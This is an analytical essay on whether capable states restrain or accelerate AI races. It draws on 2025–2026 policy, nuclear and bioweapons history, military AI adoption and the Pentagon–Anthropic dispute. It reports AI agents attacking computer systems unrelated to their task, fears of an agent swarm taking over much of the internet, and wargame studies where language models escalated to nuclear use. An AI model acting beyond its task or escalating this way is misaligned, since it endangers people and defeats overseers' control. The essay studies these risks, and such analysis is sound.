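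Carlsmith also worries that enforcing restraint worldwide tends to concentrate AI in a few governments or one international project. A badly designed agreement could give an advantage to authoritarian states that cheat. An agreement can therefore lower the risk of losing control of AI while raising the risk of tyranny, and any state strong enough to enforce it needs to be watched.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

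Official plans were mostly about getting ahead. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A month later, China's State Council published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through industry and public services. Both fit better with the general contest for technological advantage that Katzke and Futerman consider less dangerous, and neither was the all-out race for superintelligence that the commission had wanted. The distinction may make little difference to a company racing to build the best model.

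Export controls are the clearest case of a state using its capacity to change the race. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In the first race model, this should reduce the risk by widening the gap, unless it also increases enmity enough to offset this. In the earlier example, the gap was 0.3, enmity was 0.5, and the chance of disaster was 40%. If controls widen the gap to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. A control helps only if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity, and nobody has good measurements of either.

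Export controls also have to work. American prosecutors brought several cases in 2025 against people accused of smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. Each case is evidence both that chips were smuggled and that the state could detect it, so a rise in prosecutions could mean either more smuggling or better policing. More inspectors would presumably help, but a state that can block a sale can also charge for permitting it. Weak enforcement had nothing to do with President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was much better than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell to China.

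Export controls are also doubtful as an example of restraint, because they restrain somebody else. A government that wanted only to win would impose them too, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept limits on itself.

Domestic pressure for limits came largely from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive also argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could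 take over much of the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps to slow progress without giving up the United States' lead. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, as some banks do with resident supervisors. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while keeping the export controls. This plan is close to burning a lead, except that the whole American industry would do it together.

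Trump largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the episode as a test of the government's "willingness and ability" to act. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, a question that *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported with approval.

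The race models imply that Anthropic can slow down alone only by as much as it leads. If it leads OpenAI by two months, it can delay by two months. A longer delay requires its competitors to slow down too. Amodei notes that some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without the government's support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back. In this case, a weak or unwilling state makes restraint harder even for companies that want it.

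Self-interest may also explain the industry's enthusiasm for slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Anthropic's chief executive suggested slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position. It could still be a good rule, since in the simplest model a preserved gap is better than a shrinking one. But because the leader benefits, a government needs its own experts to judge such a proposal.

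The Trump administration chose self-policing. On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. It mentions possible future laws but proposes none. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's Amodei said it was only a start, while Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed the rapid construction of data centres despite local opposition, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

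During President Xi's visit in September, the American and Chinese governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to arms control theory, states would be likely to reach this kind of agreement first, because a hotline costs little and reveals few secrets. But within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

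In November, Amodei described what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host resident evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could also block dangerous training. He still opposed a full pause because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. The proposals were received coolly elsewhere, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write the rules for its own benefit.

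These two years fit the pessimistic view of capable states better than the optimistic one. The US government could police a worldwide trade in chips and bring the heads of six rival companies together. It used those abilities mainly to stay ahead, raise money and get data centres built, and it left safety to a page of voluntary commitments. Still, lack of capacity may explain part of this. Congress is slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it to Treebeard, the giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A government with few technical experts also has trouble telling a serious warning from a sales pitch. We can't tell from this episode whether a more expert government would have believed the warnings or pushed harder for the lead.

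### Recognising restraint

The clearest evidence of restraint, much better than official statements, would be a government delaying or blocking a system that would have given its own side an advantage. Amodei's waiting period is a convenient test. If American companies lead by six months, a 90-day wait would use up half the lead, and no government that cared only about winning would impose it. Rules for foreign companies, or for small domestic ones that weren't going to win anyway, would be much weaker evidence.

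Allowing inspections and shifting spending towards oversight would also count for a lot. A country that let foreign experts check its largest data centres would give up some of the secrecy that helps in a race but hinders a treaty. If the number of officials who test models and work on verification grew faster than the number who buy AI and speed up construction, the state would at least be gaining the means to restrain itself.

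Another useful test would be how a government responds to learning that its rival is further behind than it had feared. The missile race is a discouraging precedent, because the United States learned that it was far ahead and kept building. If American officials learned the same about China's AI and used the extra time for testing, better intelligence would have made the race safer. If they did not slow down at all, that would show they had never wanted the lead in order to make time for safety.

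## What nuclear and biological weapons programmes show about competent states

Governments have been trying to build nuclear weapons since 1942, and it is usually clear whether they succeeded. Their record is therefore better evidence than the short history of AI about how competence affects a race for a dangerous technology. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that well-run states were much better at getting nuclear weapons. If AI projects work the same way, a more competent state would build dangerous AI faster.

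### Which states got the bomb

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans counted 17 states whose leaders decided to build a bomb rather than merely explore the idea. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, in about 17 years on average, while Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed. Hymans left Iran's outcome open.

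The average covers only three cases, and they vary widely. South Africa needed only about five years, while North Korea began in 1980 and did not have even a minimally successful test until 2009. But the change in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the 16 projects with a known outcome succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the starting date had made no difference, the probability that all seven would be among the ten successes would be only about 1%.

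Hymans adjusted an existing list of nuclear projects, but this hardly affects the trend. He counted Yugoslavia's effort as a full project, added Syria's and removed Argentina, which he thinks never had a weapons project. All three would count as failures after 1970, so without his changes the later record would be three successes out of nine instead of three out of ten. The perfect early record depends more on his definitions, because he leaves out countries that he thinks were only exploring, such as Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland.

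Later projects should have been easier, since much of the science was public and smugglers sold the equipment. Hymans attributes the slowdown to the kind of state running the projects. Most early projects were in countries with "legal-rational" institutions, where rules and custom discourage politicians from interfering in technical decisions. Most later ones were in "neopatrimonial" states, where a ruler governs through personal loyalty and officials expect interference. A bomb project needs many scientists and engineers to cooperate, admit mistakes and settle technical questions on the evidence, which people do badly when they are frightened.

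In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's uranium centrifuge team how long it would take to get the first machine running. The scientist thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised it in one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The costly rotor cracked on its first test run, as Hymans (2012) recounts in *Botching the Bomb*. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium.

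China was much poorer than Iraq, but it tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, nine years after starting the project and three years ahead of its target. Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) largely credits the project's manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who valued expertise above political loyalty and called himself a servant of the experts. If the project had merely kept to its schedule, it would have run into the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966 and disrupted China's nuclear submarine project for years. Even Stalin gave his nuclear physicists a good deal of autonomy.

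Acemoglu and Robinson value limits on political interference because they protect citizens, but the same limits seem to have helped states build nuclear weapons.

### Rulers who could not check the work

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraq and Libya through archives and interviews. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), she argues that the main problem was that both rulers had too little control over their programmes, rather than that they meddled. They had weakened their own states to stay in power, so they had nobody who could check what the scientists told them. The leaders of Iraq's programme hid failures and delays from Saddam, who realised that he wasn't getting the full story but could not audit them.

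In 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be, according to Braut-Hegghammer's article *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks). Libya's programme was in worse condition. Some staff did not come to work because of the commute or second jobs, and sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes. Technicians left expensive equipment in its boxes, fearing that the unsteady electricity supply would break it.

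A ruler who cannot judge experts may also trust the wrong ones. Juan Perón of Argentina alienated his country's scientists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian who claimed to have nuclear secrets and turned out to be a fraud, as Hibbs (2013) notes in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*. A government with poor technical advice could make the same mistake about AI by paying for a useless project or believing a company's false assurances that its system is safe.

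Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear bomb. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had one by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. The programme had begun to make some progress after an internal reorganisation, and Kamel was buying equipment abroad. Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed from within. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have built a bomb by 1994 at the earliest, but Hymans considers that estimate too generous to the Iraqis. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, bad government delayed the bomb but would not have prevented it.

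She attributes the failures only partly to incompetence. According to a seminar report by VCDNP (2017), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, she said the main reason for both was that neither ruler made the bomb his top priority. Saddam, for example, was fighting a war with Iran for most of the 1980s.

### How well the theory holds up

Three specialists reviewed Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). They largely agreed that nuclear projects had become less successful and that management mattered, but two doubted his explanation of why some states manage projects well. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union, which he classed as neopatrimonial, ran the second most efficient project in history. The United States ran the most efficient, yet it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity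 that Hymans uses. It was also fighting the Second World War at the time, so urgency probably mattered too.

Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam mostly left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. He blamed Iraq's weak industry, its shortage of skilled staff and the chief scientist's own authoritarian style. He also asked why the same regime had succeeded with chemical weapons, biological weapons and ballistic missiles, which Hymans's theory does not readily explain. Bad government may protect the world much better from weapons that are very difficult to build than from easier ones.

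Hymans replied that states lie on a spectrum and can move along it. He argued that China's bomb project did well when a more rule-bound faction around President Liu Shaoqi had more power, and badly when Mao's faction did. This may be true, but the theory becomes hard to refute if a historian can decide afterwards which faction had more power.

Hymans's statistical test is inconclusive. The correlation between government capacity and project efficiency was −0.57 (the book printed 0.77 by mistake). The minus sign presumably means that more capable states took less time. A correlation of this size accounts for about a third of the variation, and Hymans calls the capacity index very crude and puts little weight on it.

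Money doesn't obviously explain which states succeeded in building a bomb. Those that did had an average income of $3,773 per person when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed, both in 1990 dollars. But the failed projects all began in 1970 or later, when most countries were richer than in the 1940s, and they include oil states such as Iraq and Libya. The comparison shows that money was not enough, though it may still have made a difference.

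Foreign help was not enough either. Libya bought everything the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had to sell but could not make it work. Hymans concludes that well-managed projects gain much more from outside help than badly managed ones, which may even suffer from it. But Fuhrmann's own research suggests that civilian nuclear aid encourages the spread of weapons, especially to threatened states. Hymans cites a statistical study by Alexander Montgomery that supports his view.

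### What capable states chose to do

Every state on Hymans's list had already decided to build a bomb, so the list can show how competence affected their attempts, but not whether competent states are more likely to try. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Hymans argued in an earlier book that this is mainly because most leaders shy away from the final decision. South Africa, which ran the only really efficient project begun after 1970, later gave up its bombs.

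The two superpowers made opposite choices about biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to establish a large programme using the new methods of genetic engineering, as Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. Both countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons, and the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians.

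The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. Five military facilities worked on biological weapons, along with nearly 50 institutes and factories operating under cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and Biopreparat, a supposed drug-making organisation, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Other countries did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. A state like Gaddafi's Libya could hardly have run such a programme, let alone hidden it. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* points out that the treaty made cheating easier because it did not provide for inspections.

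Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed some of the former leading scientists of the Soviet biological weapons programme for a history of it. They concluded that Moscow apparently increased its output of weaponised anthrax in the mistaken belief that the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The security dilemma apparently continued after the Americans had dropped out, because Moscow didn't believe they had. A country that slows its AI development alone could have the same trouble convincing its rivals.

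Both superpowers were highly capable, so capacity can't explain why the United States ended its biological weapons programme while the Soviet Union expanded its own. Public pressure may explain part of the difference. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* notes that Nixon faced growing criticism at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam when he gave up biological weapons. Soviet leaders faced much less pressure from their own citizens. This fits the view that checks on the state matter more than its strength, but it is only one comparison, and the American public did not stop the build-up of nuclear missiles.

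### Giving up weapons and guarding them

A state also needs competence to disarm convincingly. Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991. Its officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully with inspectors, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023) gives two reasons why Iraq failed to prove that the weapons were gone. The government feared that admitting to past lies would strengthen the case for war, and it had far more trouble making subordinates cooperate than outsiders realised. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed. A better-run Iraqi state might have convinced the inspectors, but it might also have had a nuclear bomb by then.

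Capable states also do more to keep dangerous materials away from terrorists and smugglers. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to secure such materials and control their export. A dissertation, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), tracked all UN members from 2006 to 2015 and found that states had carried out fewer than half of these duties. States with more economic capacity complied better, as did those with political will, foreign aid or membership of other arms control agreements. These are correlations, but they suggest that a state needs both the means and the wish to comply.

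When a capable state collapses, its weapons and experts remain. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* reports that the Soviet Union's successor states took over its anthrax facilities and the pathogens in them. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports continuing worries about the security of Russia's pathogen collections and about who might recruit former weapons scientists. Hymans thinks people exaggerated the similar fear about nuclear scientists, who much preferred to work in the West. Weak government after 1991 worsened a biological danger that only a strong government could have created.

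Even capable militaries have had near-accidents with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected American examples in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field, an air base in Wisconsin, turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. They were starting down the runway when someone drove out to stop them. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack.

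No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, and careful design and training are presumably part of the reason. But the states that could afford good safety systems also built most of the weapons. To take invented numbers, if a well-run state had a tenth as many accidents per weapon as a badly run one but a hundred times as many weapons, it would have ten times as many accidents. Similarly, if a competent government makes each AI system safer but deploys many more of them, the total risk could rise.

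### How far the comparison applies to AI

State organisations ran these weapons projects, but companies build frontier AI. Researchers at the leading companies presumably have much of the autonomy that Hymans thinks a project needs, whether or not the civil service is well run. A more competent American government would therefore probably speed up AI less than a more competent Iraqi government would have sped up Iraq's nuclear weapons project. The American government would affect AI mainly through power stations, building permits, chip supplies and contracts.

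Hymans's theory would become more relevant if a government took over a laboratory. A president who punished researchers for reporting bad news might slow the project down. They would probably also hesitate to report that a system was behaving dangerously, so the slower project would not necessarily be safer.

AI is also much easier to copy. Libya had the parts for a uranium enrichment plant but lacked people who could assemble them. A government that downloads a published AI model needs some hardware and a few competent engineers. Incompetence may keep most states from training a frontier model, as it kept Libya from enriching uranium, but it will do much less to stop them from using one that someone else has released. For misuse, Iraq may be the better comparison, since it produced chemical weapons despite its bad government.

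In the roundtable, Michael Chase observed that the countries most likely to build a bomb quickly, if they decided to, would be well-run American allies such as Japan and South Korea. Hymans agreed, and argued that advanced countries, including the United States, have always been the most able to cause havoc and that scholars worry too much about poor countries and terrorists. Advanced countries are probably also the most able to build frontier AI, but they have less of an advantage in misusing it, because a small group may be enough to do that.

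Hymans's data leave out safety. A project counts as a success once its bomb works, however many risks its scientists took, and the race models imply that a close rival would tempt them to take more. A government can also stop once a test succeeds, and it then has a weapon it roughly understands. AI developers have no comparable stopping point, because each system helps to build the next one. The seven-year average may be a reasonable sign that competent states finish difficult projects sooner, but it does not show whether they would keep control of what they built.

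## How governments are adopting AI for military use

Militaries buy much of their AI from companies that sell similar models for office work, so a competent military can start using a new model within weeks. Such adoption could increase risk by leaving commanders less time to think, letting automated systems escalate a conflict, fielding untested systems, or steering AI development towards weapons.

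### Less time to decide

AI can give commanders more or less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack will arrive in 30 minutes and officers need 20 minutes to work out what is happening, which leaves 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 5 minutes, they have 25 minutes. But if the enemy also uses AI and its attack arrives in 12 minutes, they have only 7. As in the security dilemma, each side's use of AI to move faster helps that side and hurts the other, so both may end up with less time than before.

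People use the time before a military decision to catch mistakes. In 1979, when a training tape set off a false alarm, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. A well-run military keeps independent checks like these and trains people to use them, but it is also better at connecting sensors, planners and weapons so that it can act faster. On balance, competence probably increases the danger of acting on a mistake, unless rivals agree to keep some decisions slow. Presidents Biden and Xi took a small step toward such an agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

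### Automated escalation

Automated systems can also react to each other before anyone understands what is happening. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were responding to one another. The exchanges later cancelled some of the trades, which would be impossible with missile strikes. If one country's drones misclassified another's evasive manoeuvre as an attack and fired, automatic air defences might fire back within seconds.

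Good command discipline helps here. Since 2012, American policy has required autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But a crew with only moments to decide may defer to a machine that is usually right. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after its computer classified the plane as an enemy missile. The American army was one of the most capable in the world. A poorer army might have trained its crew worse, but it probably would not have had a Patriot battery. As with nuclear accidents, a more competent state can make each system safer but also acquire more systems.

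### Systems nobody has tested enough

Testing is where competence could help most. Suppose an AI system makes a disastrous error once in every 1,000 uses. A hundred trials would miss the error about 90% of the time, and testers would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A military with good simulators and enough skilled testers could run 3,000 trials in a month, while a military without them would have to wait or take the risk. (Simulated trials still miss problems that arise only in situations the testers didn't think of.)

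The Pentagon already has some of this ability. Before the military uses a new version of Anthropic's Claude, the department and its cloud suppliers test the model's security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. However, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has put speed first. In his January AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, he accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

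Hegseth ordered his officials to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release and to treat this as a main criterion when buying AI. He also told them to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. A system's future funding depends mainly on how much people use it and how much it helps their missions. Officials may also cut the budgets of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

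Some of the strategy's measures could also make adoption safer, such as better simulations, higher pay for technical staff and systems built from replaceable parts, which would make it easier to drop a bad product. But Hegseth requires monthly reports that focus on how quickly projects deploy AI. An officer who delays a model to investigate a strange result would look bad in these reports, even if the delay prevented an accident. Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half in 2025.

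### Development steered towards weapons

Military spending can draw engineers and computing power towards weapons. The defence department's 70–90% share of federal AI contracts is high compared with its historical share of federal information technology spending, which Vaintrob notes has been a minority. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. This request doesn't update the 70–90% figure, because it includes items such as drones and doesn't cover other departments.

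Governments spend much less on language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, which is little compared with what frontier AI companies spend on development. Governments probably influence these companies more through the conditions they attach to contracts and the business they can take away than through the money they spend. A competent buyer can use that influence to demand reliable products or the removal of a company's restrictions.

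The seven leading projects in Hegseth's strategy include AI agents that help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a project to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Another gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that plans to put models such as xAI's Grok on military networks also change who has authority over decisions.

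### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The plan responds to weak state capacity in one area, military purchasing. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, says the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

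Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper equipment. Setting up such a command requires a law, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act. The command would strengthen the military, and setting it up without Congress could weaken a check on military power.

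A single command could make drones safer than several programmes with different rules would, by setting common standards and making one person responsible for failures. But the memo defines the mission in terms of speed, scale and cost, so safety will depend on what the commander and Congress add.

### China and the United Nations

China is pursuing what its leaders call "intelligentized" warfare. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) studied 343 of the Chinese military's AI contracts and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is now old, and public contracts leave out secret work. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. If they are right, gaps in competence are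 slowing China's adoption of military AI. Fixing the networks would mainly speed up adoption, while learning to judge which systems to trust could also make it safer.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If both timetables hold, the American command will have been operating for about a year when the experts finish.

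Compliance with a binding treaty would also be hard to check. Software determines whether a drone needs a human order to attack or can select targets itself, and a government can change that software after the inspectors leave. Capable states could help design better inspections, but in Geneva two of the most heavily armed countries were among those reluctant to bind themselves.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

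American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

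According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

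Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Most of the agencies that ordered an end to their use of Claude did so within hours. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

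On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair hearing. The government justified its three actions solely with a four-page memo by Michael, which he wrote after two of them had already happened. He had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the military was using it, or even see what the military asked it. Lin blocked the wider bans but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

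A month later the government won a separate case under a broader 2018 law, when the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an important operation fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. Hegseth's 30-day rule strengthens this argument because it makes the Pentagon depend on a constant supply of new models.

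The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly states its conditions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment. On 13 October, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the ban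 on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Who restrained whom

Anthropic's limits restrained the Pentagon less than the argument over them suggests. They were contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or detecting violations. The Pentagon could also use other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. One company's refusal doesn't keep a capability from the government if a competitor offers something almost as good.

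The courts restrained the government more effectively when Lin stopped it from punishing a critic across the whole economy. But neither court decided whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, so that question is left to Congress, existing law and the Pentagon's own rules. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman denies any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he calls illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If that is true, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting Anthropic's limits, although the two sides may have understood those limits differently.

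Hegseth has a reasonable point about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't have a supplier withdrawing permission in the middle of an operation. A company strong enough to veto military decisions would also hold unchecked power. But this only justifies choosing a different supplier, as Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, not trying to ruin the company. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

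The episode also shows that a state's capacity to carry out decisions does not ensure that the decisions are good. The government carried out Trump's order quickly, but the reasoning behind it was thin, and the officials best placed to question it did not stop it. A more efficient civil service would have cut off Claude even sooner, whereas better legal and technical advice might have prevented the wider bans if Trump and Hegseth had listened to it.

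### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to study what language models might do if commanders relied on their advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models in games where a single model ran all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons, mostly when the model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

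In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made concessions, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when there was a deadline. The effect of deadlines is worrying if military AI also shortens the time for decisions.

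We can't infer from these rates how often AI would start a real nuclear war. The models were playing characters in a story, they had to choose from a list of moves, and their choices had no real consequences. Their training data include many novels and histories in which crises lead to war. The models in Payne's games also played only against each other, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive.

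A military would be more likely to ask a model for options than to let it launch missiles. That is safer, but a tired officer might still choose from a list in which every option was too aggressive. Competent militaries could run these experiments on the models they plan to use, with their own officers and realistic intelligence, and reject models that gave reckless advice. They would need to repeat the tests for each new version, which is hard to do properly under a 30-day limit.

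### Faster or more careful

Capable militaries can adopt AI faster, but they don't always do it. Michael complained that the Pentagon had historically used too little AI, although it runs the most powerful military in the world. Ukraine has far less money and a weaker state, yet it quickly put AI-guided drones into combat because it was fighting for survival. Urgency and leadership seem to matter at least as much as general competence.

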